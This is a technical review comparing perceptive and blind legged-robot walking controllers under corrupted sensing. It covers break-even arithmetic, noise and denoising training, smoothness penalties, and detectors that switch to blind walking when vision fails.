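A hypothetical perceptive controller succeeds in 95 percent of trials with clean sensing and 50 percent with corrupted sensing, while a blind one succeeds in 80 percent of trials. They succeed equally often overall when sensing is corrupted in one third of trials (15/45). If it is corrupted in a tenth of trials, the perceptive controller succeeds in 90.5 percent overall and is clearly better. If it is corrupted in half, the perceptive controller succeeds in 72.5 percent, and the blind one is better.

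| Perceptive, clean | Perceptive, corrupted | Blind | Perceptive is better while corruption affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 80% | under 33% of trials |
| 95% | 70% | 80% | under 60% of trials |
| 95% | 50% | 90% | under 11% of trials |
| 95% | 80% | 80% | any share below 100% |
| 73.6% | 48.7% | 83.8% | never |

The last row uses Ren and colleagues' goals. Their results do have a break-even point for collisions, when the map is fully corrupted in 21 percent of runs. Below that rate, the perceptive controller spends less time in collision than the blind one.

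The break-even point is much higher when some of the terrain can't be crossed without perception. Suppose that a tenth of the trials in the first example involve a gap that the blind controller never crosses, and that the perceptive controller crosses 95 percent of the time with clean sensing and never with corrupted sensing. The blind controller's overall success rate drops to 72 percent, and the perceptive controller does better until 46 percent of trials are corrupted.

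The formula assumes that the blind controller does equally well whether or not the sensors are disturbed. That is unlikely on wet tiles or snowy stairs. If the blind controller's success rate there were 60 percent instead of 80, the break-even point in the first example would rise from 33 to 60 percent. Comparing a perceptive controller on wet tiles with a blind one on dry tiles would therefore be unfair to the perceptive one.

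The severity of a failure matters too. Suppose that a fall is ten times as bad as getting stuck, that the blind robot fails only by getting stuck, and that half of the perceptive robot's failures are falls. In the first example, the perceptive controller's 5 percent of failures then do more total harm than the blind one's 20 percent, even with perfect sensing. These proportions are invented, but Miki and colleagues found that their blind robot mostly got stuck, so the calculation is worth doing with measured values.

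Small tests cannot locate the break-even point precisely. With 50 trials for each of the three success rates, a measured break-even point of 33 percent could really be anywhere from about 5 to 60 percent. With 1,000 trials each, which is easy in simulation, the range narrows to roughly 27 to 40 percent. The share of corrupted trials has to be measured where the robot will work, for example by recording depth data there and comparing it with a laser scan.

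### Can a perceptive controller always fall back?

Miki and colleagues argue that a perceptive controller can combine the advantages of both kinds by using the terrain data when they are reliable and walking by feel otherwise. A controller that receives a map can always ignore it, so the best possible perceptive controller cannot do worse than the best possible blind one, averaged over the conditions in training.

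That guarantee covers only the average score. Suppose a height map shows a pit, such pits are real nine times out of ten, and no other reading reveals whether this one is. The controller with the best average score will probably treat every such pit as real, so it may handle a false one worse than a blind controller would. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors that never occurred in training, or training that stops short of the best controller, as probably happened with the 800-height map.

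The evidence that perceptive controllers can reliably fall back on blind walking is strongest for steps and stairs. In *CAP*, the perceptive controller's success rate on stairs stayed close to the blind controller's as the depth images got worse. With its camera covered, a real G1 still climbed stairs but failed on platforms and gaps. Miki and colleagues' ANYmal also climbed stairs with its sensors covered, and about a tenth of its training runs had simulated a map with no useful information.

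Ren and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind mostly involved quadrupeds in low-risk situations, where a late reaction does not usually cause a failure. A quadruped that bumps into a stair can raise its leg and try again, but a humanoid that steps into an unseen gap may have only a fraction of a second to get its other foot onto solid ground. Their perceptive controller, trained with only mild noise and delays in the map, failed twice as often as the blind one when the map was fully corrupted.

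Their own results also partly support the other side. A perceptive controller trained on the same kinds of corruption reached 80.5 percent of its goals with a useless map, about 3 percentage points fewer than the blind controller, and failed about as often. It had more collisions, though. Its robustness also came with less progress in training, where it never reached the hardest terrain, while both the blind controller and the ordinary perceptive one did.

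Vision is therefore most likely to make a robot less reliable on ground that it could have crossed blind, if its controller has trained mainly on good maps. In an extreme case, the controller that Wang and colleagues used for comparison could not cross even rough level ground once the camera was blocked. On ground that a blind controller cannot cross, false terrain data cannot lower the success rate below the blind controller's, but they can make a robot fall where it would otherwise have stopped.

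### The missing test with a learned attacker

None of these comparisons used a learned attacker. Shi and colleagues attacked both kinds of controller, but they used false tilt readings, commands and foot forces on the perceptive one and mainly pushes on the blind one, so the results are not comparable. Zhang, Cao and colleagues' attacker defeated walking controllers that used a height map and motion-copying controllers that did not, but the former walked over stairs and the latter danced, so those results are not comparable either.

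A fair comparison would train a new attacker against each controller, because an attacker trained on one may miss the weaknesses of the other. Both attackers would have the same limits on errors in tilt, speed and joint readings. This would show whether a correct map helps a robot withstand a false tilt reading. Training another attacker that can also falsify the map would then show how many extra falls the robot's use of the map could cause in the worst case.

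The break-even formula does not apply to such a test, because an attacker can corrupt the sensing in every trial. The relevant comparison is between the two controllers when both are under attack. In the first example, the perceptive controller's 50 percent is lower than the blind controller's 80 percent, but the 80 percent comes from trials without an attack. An attack could sharply reduce the blind controller's success rate too, since ANYmal fell without any error in its terrain data.

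## Training a controller to tolerate bad sensing

Several of the perceptive controllers in these comparisons trained on corrupted terrain data, but only some coped with it. Besides adding noise in training, engineers can give the network memory, train it to clean its images, or limit how sharply its actions change when a reading changes. They can combine any of these with the attacker-based training that repaired ANYmal's controller and improved the G1's.

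### Noise and memory

Miki and colleagues give the teacher the exact terrain and corrupt the height samples only for the student. For a sample at radius r and angle θ around a foot, the program looks up the terrain at a shifted position and then adds vertical errors:

x = r cos θ + p_x + f_x + w_x

y = r sin θ + p_y + f_y + w_y

h̃ = h(x, y) + p_z + f_z + w_z + e

The program draws the p errors for every point at every control step, the f errors for every foot at every step, and the w errors once per foot for the whole run. The last term, e, is an occasional large error. The sizes depend on which of three conditions the program picks:

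| Condition | Share of runs | What it imitates | Standard deviation of the main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good map | 60% | Normal operation | up to about 5 cm |
| Large offsets | 30% | Position drift or soft ground | about 10 cm |
| Useless map | 10% | Blocked view or failed mapping | about 30 cm |

The sizes are approximate because the paper lists seven values per condition for a model with eight settings. The program picks a condition at the start of each run and again in the middle, so the student also practises with a map that fails while the robot is walking. Training begins without height noise, which is then added gradually.

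A single noisy map rarely reveals whether it is wrong, so the student has a memory. A small network first compresses the 208 heights into 96 numbers, l. The encoder then computes

b′, m_next = RNN(o, l, m)

α = σ(g_a(b′))

b = g_b(b′) + α ⊙ l

In this equation, o is the body readings and m is the memory from the previous step. The recurrent network (RNN) combines them with the terrain numbers into a first estimate of the situation, b′. The small network g_a and the function σ turn b′ into 96 gate values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each terrain number by its gate value. The last part of the network uses the result, the belief state b, to compute the action.

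A gate value near 1 lets a terrain number through, and a value near 0 blocks it. Each foot has 24 of the 96 numbers, so the gate can block the data for one foot and let through the data for the others. The terrain numbers also enter the recurrent network without passing through the gate, so a false map can still influence b′ when every gate value is zero.

To measure what the memory and the gate contribute, Miki and colleagues trained students with and without each one. The students without memory failed to reconstruct the hidden information, such as friction. With small errors in the map, the gate brought the student's actions 5 to 17 percent closer to the teacher's, depending on the terrain. With large errors, the improvement on standard stairs was under 4 percent. The gate therefore mainly helps the controller use a good map, and the memory seems to matter more when the map is bad. All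 these differences are smaller than the spread within each test.

Miki and colleagues did not train a student without noise, so it is unknown whether training with noise made normal walking worse. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that it can, since their humanoid's controller never reached the hardest training terrain when it trained on corrupted maps.

Like ordinary domain randomization, the noise also leaves out drift that builds up over a second or two. The program redraws the f errors 50 times a second, so a network with memory can learn to average them out. If each error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the average over half a second has a standard deviation of only about 2 cm (10/√25). The w errors last for the whole run.

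### Cleaning the depth image

A simulator can supply a clean and a corrupted version of the same image, which makes it possible to train a network to undo the corruption. In *Now You See That*, Sun and colleagues add the following penalty while a student learns to imitate its teacher:

‖E(d) − E(d̃)‖²

E is the part of the network that turns an image into features, d is the clean image, and d̃ is the corrupted one. The penalty is zero if both images produce the same features. A network could achieve that by producing the same features for every image, so a second penalty keeps the features spread out.

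In simulation, the student received images that another network had altered to look like recordings from a real depth camera, and it succeeded in 98.9 percent of runs. The rate fell to 93.4 percent without the penalty on differing features, and to 90.4 percent if the training images lacked the holes that stereo matching leaves. A controller trained with only slight random noise and a few missing pixels succeeded in 43.0 percent of runs. Realistic noise in training mattered more than the penalty. The real humanoid succeeded in 88 of 90 trials, and both failures occurred as it walked down a flight of stairs. There the edge of each step partly hides the next foothold, and cleaning the image cannot recover ground that the camera never measured.

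*DPL* trains a separate network to rebuild the height map. On real depth images, Sun and colleagues measured an average height error of 3.25 cm, compared with 4.48 cm when they left out the simulated sensor noise. The error rose to 10.07 cm when they left the robot's own body out of the simulated images. They then continued training the walking controller on these imperfect maps instead of perfect ones, and the number of stumbles on a flight of ten stairs fell from eight to four. The test was small, but the idea makes sense because the controller learns to handle the mistakes that the map network actually makes.

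#### The denoising controller

*CAP*, short for Continuously Adaptive Perception-Blind Humanoid Locomotion, is a denoising controller for the Unitree G1. Its training combines five kinds of damage to the depth image:

| Damage | Mild level | Heavy level |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every pixel | low | up to 8 times the mild maximum |
| Isolated invalid pixels | 1 to 2% | 10 to 60% |
| Up to six blocked patches | 10 to 15 pixels wide | 20 to 30 pixels wide |
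| A blocked strip along one edge | 5 to 15% of the image | 15 to 60% of the image |
| Loss of the whole image | never | 5 to 40% of the run |

The image is only 64 by 48 pixels, so one patch 30 pixels wide can cover 29 percent of it. At a third level, the image can be missing for the whole run. The training program makes the damage worse for simulated robots that succeed often and milder for those that fail.

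The controller does not receive the image itself. Ten times a second, a world model, which is a recurrent network that keeps a running description of the robot and its surroundings, takes in the damaged image, the body readings and the latest actions. Its training minimises

−log p(d_clean | h, z) − log p(o | h, z) + β · KL(q ‖ p)

h is the memory, and z is a further description that the model infers from the current data. The first term is small when the model can output the clean image, and the second is small when it can reproduce the body readings. The third compares q, the estimate of z from the current data, with p, the estimate from memory alone. Making p and q similar trains the model to predict the terrain when the image is missing. The clean image shows the scene from a level camera, so the model also learns to correct for the tilt of the body.

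The controller receives 32 numbers from the world model, 16 from a second network that summarises the last five sets of body readings, and the 45 current body readings and commands. During training, the program sometimes replaces the 32 numbers with zeros, adds noise to them, or swaps in those of another simulated robot, so that the controller also learns to walk when the world model is wrong. The program does this more often when the images are worse.

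The table gives the average success rate over simulated stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles.

| Controller | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising controller | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Same, without the damage in training | 99.6% | 89.2% |
| Same, without random removal | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| Same, without the second network | 97.1% | 94.3% |
| PIE | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| Hiking | 91.3% | 47.6% |

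Hiking was trained with the same damage but still did far worse on noisy images than the denoising controller did without that training. The network's design therefore mattered at least as much as the training noise. Learning to reconstruct the terrain may explain part of the gap, but the two controllers also differ in other ways.

On clean images, the controller had the same success rate and average reward whether or not it was trained with damaged images. However, its world model runs ten times a second, so its data can be 0.1 s old. At the test speed of 0.8 m/s, the robot covers 8 cm in that time.

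*CAP* also compares blending the two sources with switching between them. With matched training, a switching version reached 86.3 percent under heavy damage on a slightly wider set of terrains, while the denoising controller reached 97.6 percent.

Random removal made little difference in the table, but it targets a rarer problem. During a long camera failure, the world model keeps predicting the terrain from before the failure. In one filmed comparison, a simulated G1 climbed four stairs onto flat ground with its camera covered. It took one unnecessary high step on the flat ground when trained with random removal, and two when trained without it.

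#### Tests on the real G1

The real G1 attempted stairs, platforms, gaps and a mixed course five times each under each camera condition. It completed all 20 trials with a clear camera and 19 of 20 with the camera partly blocked. With the camera fully covered, it completed all five stair trials but failed all five on each of the other courses. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 percent. The robot also kept walking outdoors in grass and when a flash wiped out large parts of the depth image, but the paper gives no counts for these runs.

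The failures with a covered camera come partly from the training. On platforms, gaps and hurdles, it never used the highest level of damage and limited the loss of the whole image to 5 percent of a run, so the controller had few chances to learn what to do at a gap without images. With more such training, it might have learned to stop, or to recover after missing the ground, as Ren and colleagues' blind controller did. *CAP* lists safe recovery as future work.

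The noisy test used the same five kinds of damage as the training, at levels within the training range. All five erase or scramble parts of the image, and none creates a believable false scene. If a polished floor reflects the ceiling and the image looks like a gap from training, the world model will probably output a clean picture of a gap. According to the paper, a large shift of the camera could also make the model's output unreliable. Its training covers shifts of 2 cm and tilts of up to 2°, so the 0.93° mounting error that *OmniCalib* found on another humanoid would be within that range.

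The level image could also be a weakness. The model can use the gravity reading as well as the image to level the scene, so a false tilt reading might tilt its picture of the ground. Nobody has tested this.

#### Cleaning the body readings

The same approach works without a camera. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *DAMP*, train a blind controller for the Noetix N2, a humanoid 1.2 m tall. A recurrent network turns noisy body readings into a short summary, z, and a decoder tries to recover the robot's true state, s, from it. The state includes the forward speed, the friction and the heights of the ground. The training loss is

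‖s̃ − s‖² + λ · ‖z‖₁

where s̃ is the decoder's estimate. The second term pushes most entries of z towards zero, which leaves less room for noise. The decoder is only needed in training.

Shen and colleagues removed parts one at a time and found that this loss mattered most for crossing difficult terrain. They measured how hard the terrain could become but did not test larger errors in the readings. A slow tilt error would be hard for such a network to remove, because it cannot be detected from the joint readings alone.

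### Why random noise misses a well-timed sequence

Random noise can produce any error pattern within its limits, including the worst one, but it does so very rarely. In Shi and colleagues' test with pushes, the learned attacker made five choices a second and toppled the robot with about seven in a row. Suppose each push had to point within 30° of the worst direction at that moment. A random push would do so one time in six, and seven in a row would do so about one time in 280,000. A 20-second run contains 94 overlapping series of seven, so roughly one run in 3,000 would include a dangerous one. This rough estimate fits their result that random pushes caused no fall in 1,000 trials.

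More training would produce more of these sequences, but a fall in one run out of 3,000 lowers the average reward by at most about 0.03 percent. If a more careful gait prevents the fall but lowers the reward by 0.1 percent in every run, training will favour the gait that falls.

Noise that changes slowly would produce harmful patterns more often. In the pendulum example, the worst error changes sign every 1.4 seconds, and random errors that each lasted about that long would sometimes match it. But the most harmful timing depends on the controller. If the controller's response to tilt rises from 15 to 40, the period of the most harmful sine wave falls from 3 seconds to 1.2 seconds. Training changes the response, so noise tuned to the old period may not match the new one. A learned attacker avoids this problem because it can adapt as the controller changes.

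### Limiting how sharply actions change

Another defence is to make the controller's actions less sensitive to the readings. A controller π is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L for which

‖π(o₁) − π(o₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖o₁ − o₂‖

for any two observations o₁ and o₂. The smaller L is, the less a false reading can change the action.

There are several ways to keep L small. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) limits how much each layer of the network can magnify its input, an idea close to the penalty that Shi and colleagues put on their attacker's weights. Shen and colleagues add a gradient penalty to the training loss instead, the average of

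‖∇ₒ log π(a | o)‖²

which grows when a slight change in the observation makes the chosen action much more or less likely. They did not test a version without it, so its effect on the N2 is unknown.

According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier studies on humanoids limited how strongly the controller reacts to changes in its readings mainly to stop shaky motion, and they typically set the same limit for all readings.

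#### The penalty from state-adversarial theory

Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed their penalty against attacks. Their bound on the damage depends on how much a false reading can change the action, so they add this to PPO's training loss:

½ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

μ(s) is the average action in state s, and Σ⁻¹ scales the change by the randomness that PPO adds to each action. For every state in the training data, a program searches for the false reading that changes the action most, as in the MAD attack, and training then reduces that change. Instead of searching, the program can compute an upper limit on the change, which guarantees that no reading in the allowed set does worse.

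The table shows average scores on simulated bodies. The attacked score is the lowest under five kinds of attack. The penalty was calculated with the search, not the upper limit.

| Body | Ordinary PPO | Ordinary PPO, attacked | With penalty | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 733 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

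The penalty did not lower the normal scores, and it raised the humanoid's by a quarter. It was much more effective on the humanoid than on Hopper, which still lost 60 percent of its score under attack. The five attacks did not include a learned attacker, which the group published a year later, so the attacked scores may be too high.

Zhang and colleagues also tried attacking the controller during half of its training steps, but the humanoid's normal score fell sharply to 234. Shi and colleagues' training worked, possibly because they attacked only a few of their simulated robots and started from a controller that could already walk.

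#### Smoothness on a real Go2

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, give recent evidence from a real quadruped. Their penalty compares the controller's action in the current state with its action in a nearby state, chosen at random within the distance each reading moves in one control step. The controller can therefore still act very differently in states further apart.

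Earlier versions averaged the penalty over all the training data, which hides the worst cases. Suppose that 99 states have a penalty of 1 and one has a penalty of 10. In an average, each state has 1 percent of the influence on training. Kobayashi and Yamanaka use this formula instead:

T · ln Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ / T)

where ℓᵢ is the penalty for state i and T is the average penalty. In the example, the worst state now has about 97 percent of the influence.

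On a Unitree Go2, they compared controllers with and without the penalty in ten trials of six speed commands. By the end of training, both followed the commands about equally well, and the smoothed controller used lower joint speeds and torques and less energy. But it learned more slowly and was less accurate partway through training. When they doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the ordinary controller fell and the smoothed one stayed up. They show this on video but don't say how many trials they ran.

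This result is relevant because the attack on ANYmal included sudden commands, but the Go2's sensors were not attacked. In Ant, a simulated task that rewards speed, the score fell as the smoothness penalty increased.

#### Where smoothness does not help

A penalty may not protect against a tilt error of 3° if it covers only smaller differences. Kobayashi and Yamanaka's nearby points reach that far only if the body turns 3° in one step of 0.02 s, or 150° per second, which is much faster than in ordinary walking. The gradient penalty covers an even smaller range, because it measures only the slope at each state. In one of Kobayashi and Yamanaka's tests, on a simulated double pendulum with sensor noise, it left the motion jittery. The penalty from Zhang and colleagues can cover the full 3° because it searches the whole allowed set, but they tested it only in simulation.

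A weaker response can also make a robot easier to topple. In the pendulum example, the response to the tilt reading has to exceed 10 to overcome gravity. The table shows how far a tilt error of at most 3° can make the pole lean when only this response changes:

| Response to tilt | Constant error | Worst sine wave | Worst possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18° | 27° | 34° |
| 15 | 9° | 21° | 26° |
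| 20 | 6° | 19° | 24° |
| 40 | 4° | 22° | 28° |

Lowering the response from 40 to 20 helps against the two well-timed errors. Lowering it further makes the results worse in all three columns, because less force is available to push the pole upright after the error has tipped it. A walking robot is far more complicated, but its controller also relies on the tilt reading for balance, so it would make sense to set a separate limit for each reading, with a tight one for distant terrain heights and a looser one for tilt.

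## Detecting bad vision and walking without it

Training on corrupted images helps a controller use whatever information is left in a bad image. When none is left, for example because mud covers the lens, the robot has to rely on proprioception alone. It therefore needs software that decides, several times a second, whether to trust the vision data.

The idea of switching to blind walking when vision fails is older than learned walking controllers. *Heuristic Planning for Rough Terrain Locomotion in Presence of External Disturbances* (Focchi, Orsolino and colleagues, 2018) described three layers of control for HyQ, an 85 kg quadruped. With a reliable map, the software plans the motion ahead. With a poor map, it only chooses the next foothold. A blind layer runs all the time and takes over completely when there is no map. HyQ crawled with at least three feet on the ground, so it was balanced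 whenever the layer changed. The timing of a switch is much more important for a robot that trots, jumps or walks on two legs, because it is often not balanced.

Recent systems use different signals to detect bad vision. Ren and colleagues predict from the body readings how well the robot will walk. *RENet* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measures how unfamiliar the depth image is. Wang and colleagues train a network to estimate its own uncertainty about the terrain, along with a gate that uses this estimate.

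| System | Robots | Signal | Earliest reaction | Protection against rapid switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Unitree G1 and H1 humanoids | Predicted reward, from body readings | After the robot hits or misses something | Each switch lasts for a set period |
| Zhang, Qian and colleagues | Unitree Go1 quadruped | Error in rebuilding the depth image | When the image goes bad | Averaging over recent images |
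| Wang and colleagues | Unitree Go2 quadruped | Learned gate with an uncertainty estimate | When the image goes bad | Separate thresholds for closing and reopening |

### Predicting reward from body readings

Ren and colleagues train two humanoid controllers, one perceptive and one blind. Alongside each, they train a return estimator, a network that predicts the total future reward if that controller takes over now. Each estimator's only input is a short history of body readings.

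Picking the controller with the higher predicted reward works on undisturbed ground, where the perceptive controller's prediction stays slightly higher. When the robot stumbles, however, both predictions fall together, and small estimation errors can put them in the wrong order. Ren and colleagues therefore made the software also switch to the blind controller when the predicted reward drops more than a threshold α below the blind estimator's average over the last five steps.

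In simulation, the robot reached 85.8 percent of its goals with this threshold at α = 0.5 and 77.1 percent at α = 2.0, which tolerates larger drops. Without the threshold, it reached 48.5 percent.

The next table shows how the combined system did as the height map got worse.

| Corruption of the height map | Goals reached | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 82.2% | 2.1% |
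| 70% | 82.5% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 84.8% | 2.6% |

The combination reached 82 to 85 percent of the goals at every noise level, while the perceptive controller alone dropped to 49 percent. The blind controller reached 84 percent, so the combination did not help the robot get further on this course. It collided less often than the blind controller when the map was good, but as often when the map was useless.

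In a test with a real G1, a person walked towards the robot too quickly for the height map to register them. Both predictions fell sharply on contact, and the blind controller moved the robot around the person. In another test, the researchers set the whole map to zero and let the robot step into a gap. The robot recovered by taking the blind controller's long forward step.

These estimators do not receive the map, so a false map cannot directly change their output. However, they react only after the body has been disturbed, which may be early enough at a hurdle but is too late at a cliff. They also depend on the tilt and joint readings, so a false tilt reading might trigger a switch or prevent one. Ren and colleagues tested only errors in the map.

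### Measuring how unfamiliar the image is

The Go1 controller in *RENet* has two estimator networks, one that uses depth images and body readings and one that uses body readings alone. Each produces a summary for the same action network, and a selector replaces one of the two summaries with zeros. Training alternates between the two estimators every 20 iterations on terrain such as stairs, but always uses the one with vision on gaps and high platforms.

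The selector relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. This one learns from simulated depth images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The software computes the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images over two consecutive frames, and treats vision as unreliable when this error exceeds a threshold. Zhang, Qian and colleagues set the threshold to the largest error in their simulator tests.

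They then simulated 20 robots walking on flat ground at 0.6 m/s and added noise to the images. With the vision estimator alone, the robots wobbled when salt-and-pepper noise reached 10 percent, and at 70 percent they could fall. With the selector, they quickly switched to body readings and kept walking steadily. Flat ground is the easiest terrain to walk on without vision, so the test shows that the selector detects strong noise, but not that the fallback can handle difficult terrain.

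The real Go1 walked 1 km outdoors in about 25 minutes without intervention, over grass, stairs, a steep slope, gaps and a 48 cm platform. In a separate grass test, it used vision on flat ground and in sparse grass, and switched to body readings in dense grass. Zhang, Qian and colleagues say strong outdoor light remains a weakness.

The selector also raised false alarms on high stairs. The real camera cannot measure anything closer than about 10 cm, a limit the simulated camera did not have. Whenever the robot came close to a stair edge, the image looked unfamiliar, so the selector dropped it. This did no harm because the robot could climb stairs without vision, but the same mistake in front of a gap would be more serious.

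The signal is fundamentally limited because it measures how unfamiliar an image is, not how wrong it is. The error can be large for an accurate image of an unusual place and small for a false image of an ordinary floor.

### Masked vision and a learned gate

Wang and colleagues first train a teacher controller to walk with and without a height map. The teacher turns the map into 64 numbers, z, and computes its action from the body readings and m · z. The mask m is either 1, which leaves the terrain numbers unchanged, or 0, which removes them. On rough ground, slopes and stairs, the program sets m to 0 in 40 percent of runs. On gaps, beams and high platforms, the teacher always has the map.

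The student estimates z from depth images. On ordinary terrain, the program damages the student's images in bursts that last from 0.1 to 5 seconds. Most bursts black out the image or set every pixel to the maximum distance, and the rest add strong noise or large rectangles. During a burst the teacher walks with m = 0, so the student learns to take the blind action when its image is damaged.

The student also estimates how uncertain each of the 64 numbers is. For each number, the training minimises

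½ · [(z − ẑ)² · e^(−ℓ) + ℓ]

where ẑ is the student's estimate and ℓ is the logarithm of its predicted variance. A large ℓ makes an error cost less but adds a cost of its own, so the best choice is for e^ℓ to equal the expected squared error. If the typical error is 0.1, the best ℓ is −4.6, and if it is 0.5, the best ℓ is −1.4. Wang and colleagues warn that ℓ is only a relative signal and not a calibrated measure of the error in the terrain.

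The gate is a small network that receives ℓ, ẑ and a summary of the body readings and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It trains on labels that mark which images the program damaged. The gate closes when the score falls below 0.5 and reopens only when the score reaches 0.8. The controller receives all of ẑ when the gate is open and 64 zeros when it is closed.

The system was tested in simulation under stronger damage than in training. The table shows the share of 100 runs that succeeded on each terrain at the middle difficulty level.

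| Terrain | No masking in training | Masking, no gate | Masking and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough level ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Up stairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Down stairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from learning to walk without vision. The gate adds 4 to 22 percentage points, with the largest gain when climbing stairs. Without the gate, the student should output zeros for a damaged image, but any remaining nonzero values can still disturb the action.

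#### How often the gate is wrong

Wang and colleagues also tested the gate as a detector, with a single threshold of 0.5. It missed 3 percent of damaged images of the kinds used in training, and 24 percent of two new kinds, stripes and reflection-like ellipses. The new images still almost always scored lower than clean ones (0.995 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so a higher threshold would have caught more of them. The reopening threshold of 0.8 probably helps because a closed gate stays closed through many damaged images that score above 0.5.

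The gate wrongly rejected about 0.4 percent of clean images. Roughly half the test images were damaged, so nearly every alarm was correct, but real faults may be rare. If only 1 percent of images were damaged, about three in ten alarms would be false, and at 0.1 percent about four in five would be. A false alarm does little harm on ordinary ground, where the robot can walk without vision, but before a jump it could cause a fall.

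#### Trials on a real Go2

Wang and colleagues then disturbed the camera of a real Go2 in six ways, on flat ground and on stairs with 15 cm risers. They commanded speeds of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 m/s and ran five trials of each combination. All trials on flat ground succeeded, as did all stair trials at a commanded speed of zero. The table gives the results of the other stair trials.

| Disturbance | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
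|---|---|---|
| Covered camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Flashlight | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Waving mirror | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Motion blur, added by software | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Depth image set to zero | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Random noise | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The robot succeeded in 53 of these 60 trials, and blur caused five of the seven failures. The flashlight and the mirror led to one failure each, which may be chance. The robot handled the covered camera better than the blurred one, probably because a black image is easy to recognise and the student had trained on such images. Blur leaves a smooth image that still resembles stairs, so the gate may have stayed open.

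The blur mixed each image with earlier ones, using a weight of 0.8. If that was the weight of the old images, the data were on average four frames old, or 0.4 s at the controller's ten images a second. At 1 m/s, the stairs would then appear 40 cm from their true position, which is more than one 30 cm tread.

### How a switch can fail

A switch can come too late. In *RENet*, the software smooths its decision with

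P_new = 0.9 · P_old + 0.1 · (1 if the image looks normal, otherwise 0)

and uses vision while P is above 0.5. After a long series of good images P is close to 1, and it takes seven bad ones in a row to bring it below 0.5 (0.9⁷ = 0.48). If P is updated with the images, ten times a second, the delay is 0.7 s, and at 50 updates a second it is 0.14 s. Zhang, Qian and colleagues report a delay of under 0.04 s, which would need at least 175 updates a second, so that figure probably does not describe a sudden loss of a good image.

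Without smoothing, a switch can flicker. If a gate's score alternated between 0.45 and 0.55, a single threshold at 0.5 would change the controller's input with every image. With Wang and colleagues' two thresholds, the gate closes once and stays closed. Using two thresholds does not delay closing, whereas averaging delays both closing and reopening. Ren and colleagues instead choose a controller for a set period at a time. Their robot reached 60 percent of its goals with a period of one control step, 70 percent with five, 82 percent with 50 and 78 percent with 100. With very short periods, the two controllers interrupted each other's movements.

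Changing controllers can also make the joint targets jump. Wang and colleagues' simulated motors have a stiffness of 25 Nm per radian, so if the new target for a knee differs from the old one by 0.4 rad, the torque changes at once by 10 Nm, a third of the 30 Nm limit. *Discovery of skill switching criteria for learning agile quadruped locomotion* (2025) reports a similar problem with switches between gaits, rather than between vision and blind walking. Its quadruped failed when an operator switched it from bounding to galloping, and the robot's power protection sometimes shut it down.

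Such jumps are avoidable. In *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025), each controller receives the previous two actions as input and trains with a reward for smoothness, and an observer can hardly notice the switch. Wang and colleagues and Zhang, Qian and colleagues reduce the jumps by using one action network for both modes, so only part of its input changes.

The timing of a switch away from vision matters most during a jump. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the predicted uncertainty rose sharply while the robot was in the air over a gap, because the edges had left the camera's view, and fell again after landing. A rule that dropped vision whenever uncertainty was high would have dropped it in mid-air. Wang and colleagues had trained their gate on undamaged images of gaps, with a target of always staying open. Ren and colleagues forbid switching while the joints move fast.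 *Locomotion Beyond Feet* (2026) describes a humanoid that climbs and crawls, and whose software similarly ignores its visual classifier until a transition between skills is complete. However, these rules also block a switch that the robot needs.

#### Images that look normal but are false

Both an autoencoder and a learned gate would probably accept a depth image taken through glass, because it shows an ordinary floor, like many clean training images. Ren and colleagues' estimators would react when the robot hit the glass.

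Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested a transparent obstacle and a block of uneven foam, whose apparent height was wrong. The Go1 coped with both, though they give no success rates. They credit the vision estimator, not the selector. The estimator also receives body readings and could correct the false terrain after contact. A false pit in a shiny floor could be more dangerous, because it may look like a gap from training and make the robot jump.

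An attacker could look for such images. None of the three studies trained an attacker against its detector, so their results are little evidence of how the detectors handle deliberate errors. The detector would also be a new target. An attacker who cannot create a convincing false scene could still shine a light into the camera just before a gap, so that the detector makes the robot walk without vision there.

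### Hard switching and continuous blending

A hard switch either uses the terrain data or removes them completely. Wang and colleagues chose it because their teacher trained only with full terrain data or none. If the gate let half of ẑ through, the action network would receive values it had never encountered. A hard switch also blocks all of a false image, and engineers can test its two modes separately. But it treats an image with one damaged corner the same as a black one.

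The denoising controller in *CAP* continuously blends vision and proprioception instead of switching between them. *CAP* also tests a hard-switching version, modelled on *RENet* and trained with only mild image noise. With heavily damaged images, the switching version succeeded in 81 percent of runs on stairs, where blind walking works, and in none on platforms, gaps or hurdles. The blended controller succeeded in at least 97 percent of runs on each terrain, so the damaged images still contained useful information.

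The blended controller also did better than the hard switch with matched training, but this comparison needs more care. The designers tried ten thresholds for the switch and kept the one that worked best, which was the highest, at 16 times the starting value. With that threshold, the robot used its blind mode less than 1 percent of the time at every stage of the test, which included a fully covered camera on stairs. This supports the view that a controller trained on damaged images should keep using them, but the comparison does not show how blending would do against a switch that detects total failure well.

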